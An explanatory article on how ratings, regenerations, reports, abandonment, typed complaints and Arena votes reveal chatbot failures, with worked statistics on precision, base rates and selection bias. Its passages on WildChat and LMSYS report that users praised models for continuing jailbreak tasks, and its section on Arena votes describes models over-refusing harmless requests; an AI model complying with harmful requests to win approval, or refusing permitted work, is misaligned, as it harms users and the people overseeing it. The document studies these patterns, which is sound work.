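# Chatbot user feedback as evidence of model failure: what ratings, regenerations, reports and abandoned conversations indicate

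## The signals users give and how to read them as labels

Chatbot user feedback is anything a person does that the company running the chatbot can read as a judgement of one of its answers, such as clicking a thumbs-down button, typing a complaint into the chat, asking for another try or closing the window. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write a reply to almost any request. Most of those requests have no answer key, and companies can check only a small fraction of the replies by hand, but users read nearly all of them. Their reactions are an inexpensive source of evidence about where a model goes wrong, and companies also use them in training. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used feedback on false answers from the buttons in its interface, together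 with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up.

Feedback signals can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumb, a star rating, a vote or a report. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, correcting the chatbot, editing its text or leaving. The company hopes to use these signals to find model failure, which is an answer that is wrong, harmful or unfit for the request, whether or not the user minds. But a feedback signal shows, at best, that somebody minded. An analyst who labels every thumbs-down answer as a failure therefore ends up with noisy labels, because some of those answers are not failures and a great many failures go unlabelled.

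### What users do, and what it costs them

A user who asks for the capital of Australia and reads "Sydney" can give a thumbs-down with one click. In the May 2023 version of ChatGPT, which Cooper and Zafiroglu documented, clicking either thumb opened a window for a written comment, with checkboxes that followed developers' aims for such models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The comment and checkboxes hold most of the information an investigator would want, but filling them in takes more effort than clicking a thumb.

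Regeneration means asking the chatbot for another answer to the same message. It also takes one click, but users do it for their own benefit. A man who wants a toast for his sister's wedding may regenerate four times because the first attempt was bad, or because he wants five toasts to choose from. In 2023, ChatGPT asked users after a regeneration whether the new answer was better, worse or the same, to try to turn an implicit signal into an explicit one.

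A report is a formal notice to the company that an answer is harmful or breaks the company's rules, for instance an answer that encourages a user to stop eating. Filing one usually involves choosing a category or writing an explanation, so reports tend to come from people who feel strongly or have another incentive. In December 2022, for example, OpenAI ran a contest for reports of risks and harms submitted through an online form, and offered winners $500 in credits for its services.

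Users can type a complaint such as "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" in a few seconds. They address it to the chatbot rather than the company because they want a better answer, so complaints come mostly from people who still want something from the conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts these complaints into four groups: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, or asks for clarification. Some messages fit no single group. In an example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a user wrote "Good answer" and, in the same message, asked the chatbot to continue from step 17, where it had evidently stopped short. Such mixed messages made up only 5 of the 443 user turns in the paper's hand-labelled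 sample.

Abandonment means leaving a conversation without a closing message or judgement. It takes no effort, and everybody does it. A cook who asks how long to boil an egg, reads the answer and closes the tab leaves the same record in the log as an accountant who gives up after a third broken spreadsheet formula.

People who give explicit feedback are not a cross-section of users. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people, aiming to reach ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback. More than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men. These figures partly reflect recruitment through social media, developer forums and a paid survey platform, so they are a poor guide to raters in general. The researchers' observation about the interface is more reliable. They note that its buttons encourage quick, individual verdicts on the chatbot's performance and discourage discussion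 among users. The buttons also give users no way to object to an entire use of chatbots, such as grading essays.

### What a thumbs-down can mean

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a court ruling and gives the result a thumbs-down. The chatbot may have invented a quotation from the judge, a clear error, or refused because it misclassified the question as a request for legal advice. The summary may be accurate but run to eight bullet points when the user wanted two sentences, or it may correctly report a ruling that the user hates. The user may also have misremembered the case, pressed the button by accident, or joined a group that agreed to vote down every answer on the subject.

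The feedback button produces the same record whether the user objects to an invented quotation, a refusal or a long answer. Only the invented quotation is always a failure. A refusal can be a failure or exactly the right response, depending on the request, and a long answer is a failure if the user asked for two sentences.

Many typed complaints are about the user's own wishes. In one example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a person asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should have been vegan. That is a fair instruction, but it is no evidence against the recipe, since the request didn't mention it. The researchers had a language model decide which complaints ought to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and it selected 47.9% of them. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of the model's verdicts agreed with 86.1%, so the figure is rough, but about half of these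 complaints seem to have been personal.

A complaint can still be a good guide to repairing an answer, even where it is a poor label for counting failures. The same researchers gave models a flawed answer to revise, with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model dealt with the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. Another model scored the revisions, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The complaint also helped on errors the researchers had planted, where the agreement was 0.81.

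### From a thumbs-down to a probability

Judging how good a label is requires four terms. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that get flagged. The base rate is the share of all answers that are failures. Selection bias is the distortion that arises because the people who give feedback, and the answers they give it on, are not typical.

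Write π for the base rate, *a* for the chance that a failure draws a thumbs-down, and *b* for the chance that a sound answer draws one. Bayes' rule then gives the precision of a thumbs-down:

P(failure | down) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are failures and get a thumbs-down, and the denominator is the share of all answers that get a thumbs-down. In an invented example, a chatbot gives one million answers, and 10% of them are failures (the base rate). Users give a thumbs-down to 3% of the failures and 0.5% of the sound answers.

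| Invented example | Thumbs-down | No thumbs-down | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Sound answers | 4,500 | 895,500 | 900,000 |
| All answers | 7,500 | 992,500 | 1,000,000 |

Users in this example press the button on 3% of failures (the recall), which is six times the rate for sound answers. Still, only 40% of presses are on failures (the precision), because sound answers outnumber failures nine to one and even a small rate of stray clicks on them adds up.

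The 7,500 thumbs-down are still worth reading to find failures, because four in ten mark real ones, compared with one in ten answers in a random sample. But a change in their number doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the number of failures. If the company ships a version that correctly refuses more requests, and users' irritation raises *b* from 0.5% to 1%, thumbs-down rise from 7,500 to 12,000 with no additional failures, and precision drops to 25%. Precision also drops when the model improves, because a larger share of the thumbs-down then falls on good answers. If failures fall to 5% of answers and users behave as before, 24% of thumbs-down mark real failures.

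In practice the company knows the 7,500 but none of the quantities in the formula. The same count would arise if 5% of answers were failures and users marked 5.5% of them, or if 20% were failures and users marked 1.75%, with *b* at 0.5% in both cases. Counting thumbs-up as well does not determine the failure rate. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) work through a simpler case, in which all ratings are correct and the only problem is that unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. There are three unknowns (the share of good answers, the response rate of happy users, and the response rate of unhappy ones) but only two observed counts, so infinitely many combinations fit the data. Real feedback involves more unknowns because users also rate some answers incorrectly.

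Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco used a simulation to measure how much selective rating can distort estimates of answer quality. They took a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the plain average of the ratings gave 26%. Several statistical corrections that made few assumptions about users were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. A correction that also assumed typical response rates gave 55%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%.

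That result depended heavily on the assumptions. The researchers assumed that unhappy users were around 2.5 times as eager to give feedback as happy ones, and the simulation drew this ratio from a range of 1 to 10 with a midpoint near 3. When they removed the extra eagerness of unhappy users, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5, so a correction can make the estimate worse when a company guesses wrong about its users. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a live system whose ratings implied 34% quality against a "recovered" 83%. Those figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a technical disclosure that shares an author with the Cisco paper, and "recovered" suggests that the 83% is itself the output of a correction. The figures illustrate how large the gap might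 be, but they are weak evidence of its actual size.

### Noise that more ratings do not remove

It is tempting to answer that individual thumbs are unreliable but millions of them must average out. This is true of one kind of noise. If *a* and *b* are the same for every answer and every user, the share of answers with a thumbs-down in any large batch is b + π(a − b), or 0.75% in the invented example. Chance fluctuations around that value shrink as ratings pile up. As long as *a* exceeds *b*, a version of the chatbot with more failures will collect more thumbs-down, and a company that knew *a* and *b* could solve for π. (Precision stays at 40% however many ratings come in. What averages out is the error in the rate, and each single mark remains as doubtful as before.)

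Statisticians call this class-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class, here failure or sound. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) distinguishes it from instance-dependent noise, where the chance varies with the item's features. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) adds labeler-dependent noise, where the chance also varies with the person who gives the label. Chatbot ratings plausibly have all three. A programmer can run the code and find a bug within a minute, while a reader with no independent knowledge of the Thirty Years' War will not notice a wrong date. Suppose coding and history answers both have a failure rate of 10% and *b* is 0.5% for both, but users mark 10% of the coding failures and only 0.5% of the history ones. Coding then gets a thumbs-down on 1.45% of its answers and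 history on 0.5%. Coding looks almost three times as bad even though the failure rates are equal, and collecting more ratings would make the company more confident in that mistaken comparison.

For some requests, a thumbs-down may be evidence that the answer was sound. A standard condition in this literature is that the error rates for missed failures and false alarms sum to less than 1 for every kind of item. For thumbs, this means that *a*, the rate of thumbs-down on failures, must always be greater than *b*, the rate on sound answers. People who ask for help writing fake reviews are annoyed by a refusal, which is the sound answer, and glad to get convincing reviews, which are the failure. Here *b* exceeds *a*, so each thumbs-down makes it less likely that the answer was a failure.

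*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, withstand uniform or class-dependent mislabelling up to a tipping point, but lose accuracy at much lower levels of noise when the errors depend on features of the items. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test showing that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset, did depend on the item. Chat ratings are probably at least as prone to such errors, because annoyance at a refusal can also affect how users rate it.

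Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without some clean ones or strong assumptions about the data. For a chatbot company, clean samples are answers that reviewers have read and judged without regard to the thumbs. Reviewing a modest random sample of thumbs-down answers estimates the precision, and reviewing a modest random sample of all answers estimates the base rate. Recall can then be calculated from these two rates and the numbers of thumbs-down answers and total answers. In the invented example, it is 40% of 7,500 divided by 10% of one million, or 3%. To see where the noise depends on topic or user, the company would have to repeat both reviews within each group, which quickly becomes expensive.

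### Why no feedback is not approval

In the example, 97,000 of the 992,500 answers without a thumbs-down are failures, or 9.8%, compared with 10% of all answers. The absence of a thumbs-down is therefore almost no evidence that an answer succeeded. A dashboard that counted every unmarked answer as a success would show a success rate of 99.25% when the true rate is 90%.

Users have many reasons not to react when a chatbot fails. They may not know that the answer is wrong, which is likely with the questions they most need help on. They may notice the mistake and fix it themselves, or decide that reporting it is not their job. A failure is unreported if the user shows no reaction to it, and researchers have estimated the share of unreported failures in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Users can even give a thumbs-up to failures they enjoy, such as flattery.

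Feedback rates also vary by topic. In the disclosure that Morandi and Viswanathan draw on, users give explicit feedback on between 0.5% and 5% of interactions, and the highest rate for any topic is 10 to 30 times the lowest. A topic may therefore have no complaints because its users rarely give feedback, even if the chatbot fails there.

### Systems that act on dissatisfaction

Companies were using behaviour to judge whether users were satisfied before the present chatbots existed. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) at Amazon describe how the voice assistant Alexa could learn from what customers do when they are dissatisfied. The signs they list are stopping or cancelling the exchange, talking over the assistant, leaving before the task is complete, starting the next sentence with "no" or "I said", sounding frustrated, and rephrasing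 the request. They also include the assistant's own responses, such as "I don't know that one", and its failure to respond at all.

In the system designed by Park and colleagues, an automatic tool uses implicit feedback to tag each turn as a defect or not, and a second model learns to predict the tags, which are treated as ground truth. Park and colleagues acknowledge that implicit feedback is noisy, so they keep only the defects that the second model predicts with high confidence, which they reason are repeated and systematic. When a customer rephrases a request and the new wording works, the system takes its interpretation of the new wording as the correct interpretation of the original.

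Retraining helped somewhat. In a side-by-side comparison on 2,000 requests, the retrained system interpreted 367 better than the old one and 196 worse, with nearly all the rest tied. The gains were large for general knowledge questions and close to nothing for shopping. But the setting was favourable, because a request to play a song has a right interpretation, the customer hears at once whether the song is wrong, and a second try shows what they meant. Filtering for repeated defects is a sensible defence against random noise, but it does nothing against systematic noise, because if customers reliably complain about a correct response, their complaints will pass the filter.

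Six years later another Amazon team made a similar assumption for AI agents, chatbots that look things up and operate software for the user. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that searches old conversations for unhappy users, identifies the document or instruction that misled the agent, and proposes a repair. The system gives each sign of dissatisfaction a weight and multiplies that weight by its confidence that the sign is present. If the highest product in the conversation reaches 0.7, the system sends the case on for diagnosis. A thumbs-down, a failed tool call and session abandonment each have the full weight of 1.0, and any one of them is enough to send the case on automatically. Rephrasing has a weight of 0.8.

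So a closed window, which the user may not have meant as a judgement, ranks equal to a deliberate click and above a user's statement that the agent misunderstood. Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent here, because their notes on processing the detector's output give abandonment (with "Never mind" and "Forget it" as examples) a weight of 0.5, which is too low to reach the threshold alone. The first rule sends every abandoned session to diagnosis, while the second sends only those where something else is wrong. On a busy service, the choice between them would determine much of the workload.

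Later stages offer some protection. The component that proposes repairs checks the documents itself, may find that no action is needed, and passes its proposals to a person. How much protection this gives is unknown because the published test could not measure it. Zhao and colleagues used 75 synthetic conversations, 60 with a dissatisfied user and a planted fault and 15 with neither, so in the formula *b* was zero by construction and the base rate was 80%. The detector found every dissatisfied user and raised no false alarms, and so did a plain prompt asking a language model whether the user was dissatisfied. Both results concern the detection of dissatisfaction. A test of whether dissatisfaction indicates failure would also have needed users who press thumbs-down because they dislike a strict refund policy that the agent has stated correctly.

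## Complaints typed into WildChat and LMSYS conversations

Companies keep most of their chat logs private, but researchers can read user complaints in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), which each contain about a million conversations. Several teams have searched them for messages in which users object to an answer, and have tried to assess how useful those objections are as evidence.

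### Ordinary users and testers

People joined WildChat to use ChatGPT for free. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe how they offered access in exchange for permission to collect the conversations, which total more than 2.5 million turns. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which studies failures in WildChat that drew no complaint. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only data from before September 2024 because the later data contain huge spikes of traffic that do not look like people chatting.

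The LMSYS conversations come from two websites, a demo of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question and rank the answers of two unnamed models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 and involved 25 models. The English ones average 1.9 user messages, while WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns. The collections also differ in topic. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, reports a cluster of WildChat users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS.

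The same complaint can mean different things in WildChat and LMSYS conversations. A WildChat user who types "that's wrong" about a tax calculation probably needs the right figure, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena may type it about a correct sum to see whether the model changes its answer. Both collections also record models that companies have since replaced, so the rates of particular faults describe those older models.

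### Five kinds of feedback

Most of this research sorts feedback with a scheme from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from public chats. The scheme covers praise ("Great job!") and the four kinds of complaint described earlier: rephrasing ("By house, I mean apartments, not condo"), pointing out an error and correcting it ("No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday"), pointing out an error without correcting it ("That is incorrect"), and asking for clarification ("Are you sure?").

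Some of these are easier to check than others. If a user says they asked for Tuesday, an analyst can look for the word in the earlier message. Checking "That is incorrect" requires someone who knows the subject. The rephrasing about houses is weak evidence of failure because the original word was ambiguous.

The definition of clarification also differs between papers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* defines it as asking for information that the answer left out, while the 2026 paper by Don-Yehiya and colleagues defines it as expressing doubt or asking the chatbot to verify its output. Counts of this type from the two papers are not comparable, because a missing step in a set of instructions is often a failure, while a user can doubt a good answer.

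### How often users complain

Liu, Zhang and Choi took 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first. Two of the authors labelled about 54 of the conversations independently. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type. After dropping one LMSYS conversation with a faulty label, they reported these counts:

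| User message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Nearly all of this feedback was negative, but the percentages are far too high to represent ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations came from the 2024 paper and already had feedback marked in them. Every WildChat conversation in the sample had at least two user messages, while most in the full collection have only one. Long conversations are also a biased sample, since a user who gets a good answer often has no reason to write a fifth message.

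*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much lower rate in a much larger set of conversations. It used GPT-4 to label the 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. GPT-4 found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of them, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9%) and satisfaction in 5,447. The true share of dissatisfied conversations could well be higher, because GPT-4 missed about half of the dissatisfied messages in a test. Even if the share were double, more than four in five of these conversations would contain no complaint.

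### How well software recognises a complaint

A million conversations are too many to read, so researchers use language models to find the complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it against their own labels. Only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints, and it found 58% of the real ones. On the simpler task of detecting any feedback, good or bad, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%. These figures are a little uncertain, because the paper's error counts imply that 67% of the test messages contained feedback with one prompt and 84% with another, although the messages should have been the same.

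GPT-4 did better in a study by Shi and colleagues. On 50 conversations that human experts had labelled, it detected dissatisfaction with 83.3% precision and 48.4% recall. Its agreement with the experts (a kappa of 0.50) was close to the experts' agreement with one another (0.54), so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as dissatisfaction. The experts agreed more about satisfaction (0.70).

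Precision is probably below 83.3% for WildChat as a whole. The published accuracy figures imply that about 30% of the messages in the expert sample expressed dissatisfaction, whereas GPT-4 flagged 4.4% of the messages in the full collection. A lower base rate reduces precision, as it does for thumbs-down.

An automated count of complaints therefore contains errors, because some flagged messages are not complaints and some real complaints are about sound answers.

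### Refusals, vague requests and praise for jailbreaks

A user might complain because the chatbot refused, or because the request was too vague for any answer to satisfy them. Liu and colleagues tested both explanations. To test the first, they used their detector to collect 1,000 answers that preceded a complaint, 1,000 that preceded praise and 1,000 at random from each collection, then grouped the answers by meaning to find the refusals. Around 2.5% of LMSYS answers and under 1% of WildChat answers were refusals, and the rate was about the same before complaints as elsewhere. The researchers concluded that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers.

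The detector's frequent errors weaken the comparison between groups. If 30% of the flagged messages were real complaints, most answers in the "before a complaint" group did not precede a real one, which would have shrunk any real difference between the groups. For example, if refusals made up 5% of answers before real complaints and 2.5% of other answers, the mixed group would contain 3.25% refusals. The difference between 3.25% and 2.5% could easily arise by chance in samples of 1,000.

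The broader conclusion, that refusals cause few of the complaints, has better support. Refusals made up less than 3% of the group, and real complaints made up about 30%. Even if every refusal had drawn a real complaint, refusals would account for at most a tenth of the complaints. This applies only to typed complaints, because a person voting between two answers can compare a refusal with the other model's response.

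The researchers scored the quality of requests on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and relevance to the real world. In LMSYS, requests that led to a complaint scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.31 for random requests, so some LMSYS complaints may result from poor requests. In WildChat, the two averages were nearly the same, at 0.32 for requests that led to a complaint and 0.31 for random requests.

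Praise was the more worrying signal. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise had the lowest quality of all (0.18). The researchers read them and found that many were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), with users encouraging the model to carry on with a harmful task. In both collections, requests that led to praise also had slightly higher automatic toxicity scores, and the researchers noticed that users tend to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. A company that counted this praise as success would be rewarding failures.

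In WildChat, praised requests scored highest (0.33), mainly because they scored 0.55 for creativity, against 0.24 for random requests. WildChat users seem to give praise when they enjoy creative writing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the high score may reflect good answers to concrete, challenging requests, but praised requests were less specific than random ones (0.17 against 0.24).

### What users were dissatisfied about

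Shi and colleagues also asked their experts why each dissatisfied user was unhappy. The experts chose from nine reasons, and the published breakdown contains eight of them. (The missing one is a perceived decline in quality compared with earlier experience.)

| Reason | What the user does | Share of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks the chatbot to revise its answer, or repeats similar questions | 50.36% |
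| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 18.55% |
| Negative feedback | Expresses frustration, annoyance or anger | 9.64% |
| Style | Wants a different format, length or tone | 6.99% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants more specific or useful information | 5.54% |
| Unrealistic expectation | Does not accept what the chatbot cannot do | 4.82% |
| Ignored | Implies that the answer missed the request | 3.86% |
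| No engagement | Does not respond to the chatbot's questions or suggestions | 0.24% |

Requests for revision are the largest category but the least informative, because the user may have received a faulty answer or may be refining a good one, as people do with a cover letter. The reasons that most clearly suggest a failure (factual errors, missing detail and ignored requests) add up to 28%. Style and unrealistic expectations, which mostly suggest something other than failure, add up to 12%.

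Even the 18.55% for factual errors may include mistaken complaints. The experts recorded that the user had pointed out a mistake, and the category's definition did not require them to check whether the chatbot had made one. A user who wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be counted with one who corrects a real error. The sample is also small, at 50 conversations. The percentages fit a total of 415 labels exactly, but one message could contribute several labels because at least two experts labelled each conversation.

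### Personal wishes and general faults

A complaint is hard to interpret without the original request. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a vegan pasta recipe only after the chatbot has answered. In the five-part scheme, this message is an error with a correction, the same type as "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday." A perfect detector would flag both messages, but only the user who wanted Tuesday had said so beforehand. If the pasta user's first message had asked for a vegan recipe, the same complaint would indicate a failure.

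The chatbot should still respond with a vegan recipe. But if a company uses the exchange for training and records the vegan version as the better answer to "a pasta recipe", it teaches the model to leave out the cheese for everybody.

To try to prevent this, the researchers filtered the complaints, which came from ShareLM, a pool of public chat datasets. They instructed a Google model, Gemini-3-Flash, to keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, and to discard matters of taste or personal circumstance, such as "Make it shorter". The filter kept 47.9% of complaints as relevant to everyone.

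The 86.1% agreement in the human check somewhat understates the filter's accuracy, because the annotator marked only 7.3% of its answers as incorrect and lacked the knowledge to judge the other 6.6%. Among the answers the annotator could judge, agreement was about 92%. However, the annotator could see the model's answers and reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement. A stricter check would have had people sort the complaints before seeing the model's answers.

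### The dispute over usefulness

The 2024 paper found the feedback it extracted useful for training models. Liu and colleagues found mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than most of the models in the logs, write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one from the request alone and the other from the request, the original answer and the complaint. A reward model, which scores answers for quality, then compared the two. When the reward model was given the complaint, it scored the complaint-informed answer higher in 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases. When it was given only the original request, those figures fell to 19% and 9%.

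Some of that drop is to be expected, as the pasta example suggests. A judge that reads only "a pasta recipe" has no reason to prefer a vegan one and may mark it down for leaving out the usual ingredients.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 conversations with rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 fairly short questions, models trained on complaint-informed answers beat models trained on fresh answers to random requests in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, the complaint-informed models did worse in all four. The worst case was Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, which scored 31.8 with complaint-informed answers and 56.2 with answers to random requests. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to guess what users leave unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely.

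They also tried a simpler method, training the model towards answers that drew praise and away from answers that drew complaints. This improved Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score, but with LMSYS feedback it lowered Vicuna-7B's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. The drop is not very surprising, given how much of the LMSYS praise was for jailbreaks.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the complaints are useful and the judge models are at fault. Complaints had raised their larger model's success rate on real conversations from 70% to 89%. But when a judge model compared that model's revisions, it chose the one written without the complaint in 55.4% of cases and the one written with it in 32.5%. In the 215 cases where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose the other revision 62.8% of the time. For the smaller model, the judge chose the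 unfixed answer in 40.5% of 274 such cases.

They attribute this to the kind of changes models make. In a test with planted errors, a model that was given the complaint made more changes to content, such as correcting a fact, while a model without it was more likely to change tone or formatting. The judge seems to have favored the changes to tone and formatting.

Part of the disagreement comes from which messages each study used as complaints. Liu and colleagues used everything their detector flagged, including personal wishes and messages that were not complaints, so many of their complaint-informed answers responded to something that should not have changed the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out personal wishes, but their judge still preferred the revisions written without the complaint. Personal wishes therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the filter missed many of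 them.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the 89% figure makes it look. The figure measures whether the revision did what the user asked for in the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. One model both selected the 215 cases and decided which revisions had succeeded, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the selection.

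The planted errors provide a firmer test. The researchers had a model damage strong answers to difficult questions, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The larger model repaired 95.6% of these answers with a complaint that explained the fix and 86.3% without one. When the model made the repair only with the complaint, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases and the broken one in 39.0%. On this test, the model that checked the repairs agreed well with human annotators, which is good reason to believe that judges overlook real fixes, though less often than the real conversations suggested.

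Even vague complaints helped. In a smaller run, the larger model repaired 92.8% of the damaged answers when the complaint named the problem without giving the solution, and 89.7% when the complaint said only that the answer was wrong. But every complaint in this test was correct, because a model wrote each one to match a planted error. The test therefore measures how much correct complaints help, and a company using its own logs would first have to find out which complaints are correct.

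## Refusals, style and disagreement in Chatbot Arena votes

A user who types "That is incorrect" has seen only one answer, so the complaint doesn't show what the user would have preferred. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can vote for one, click "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models if they can't decide. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, explains that the site uses comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to follow one grading scale. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

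### What a pair of answers controls for

Asking users to compare two answers can remove some of the noise that makes thumbs ratings difficult to compare across users and subjects. If a strict user marks every answer down by the same amount, her thumbs ratings make the chatbot look worse, but her vote between two answers stays the same because both lose equally. The effects of a bad mood or a hard topic can cancel out in the same way.

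That leaves differences between the answers, such as one refusing while the other complies, or one being longer. With thousands of votes, a researcher can estimate how strongly each difference correlates with losing the vote. This requires the text of both answers, which the Arena has released for some of its votes. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), the latest public release contains 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, along with the conversations.

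If most visitors like bullet points, models that use them gain an advantage that does not average out over many votes. A vote also only compares two answers, so the winner may be a failure too, and visitors can say so only by choosing "both are bad". Some visitors vote without reading. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran a similar site for a few days, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and its checks removed 125 of 1,444 votes.

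### The penalty for refusing

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used Arena votes to measure how refusals affect a model's chances of winning a comparison. He started with 57,477 comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor had asked a single question. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort all the answers into five types. In a refusal, the model doesn't answer the question, while in a disclaimer it gives a warning but still tries to answer. The reason for either can be ethical, as when a model won't explain how to hack a computer, or technical, as when it has no access to the current gold price.

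| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. In Pasch's regression, which controlled for the competing models, the length of their answers and how closely each answer related to the question, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical one by 21.4. The classifier agreed with Pasch's own labels on 88% of held-out answers. Errors at that rate could confuse the two kinds of refusal, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 36% to 8%.

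It is less certain that voters object to the ethics. Ethical and technical refusals respond to different questions, so they compete with different answers. A refusal to tell a rude joke may compete with a joke, while a refusal to give the gold price may compete with an invented price, which the visitor may know enough to distrust. Some of the gap between 4% and 13% could come from the quality of the competing answers.

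The wording of ethical refusals probably also contributes. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of 3,200 answers, found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. In Pasch's data, the win rate of ethical refusals rose 9 points with each standard deviation of length. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 people, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least.

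Many of the refusals that lost were probably failures. Pasch ran the refused questions through OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects violent, sexual, hateful and illegal content, and it left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged questions included requests for light-hearted jokes and for help with cheating in video games. The tool can miss harmful requests, but a model that won't help someone cheat in a video game is usually being too cautious, and a vote against it fairly marks the refusal as a failure.

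But voters also disliked refusals of the flagged questions. They won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for refusals of unflagged questions. (Pasch's breakdown of the flagged questions by category may contain an error, because the rows for sexual and violent requests have identical percentages despite containing 42 and 234 questions.) In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people seem to have judged refusals much more by how they felt to receive than by whether the request deserved one. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%.

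In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fitted a model of user choice to Arena votes. They concluded that companies with closed models offer better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. A weaker model can therefore gain votes by answering requests that a better one refuses.

### Why so few complaints follow refusals

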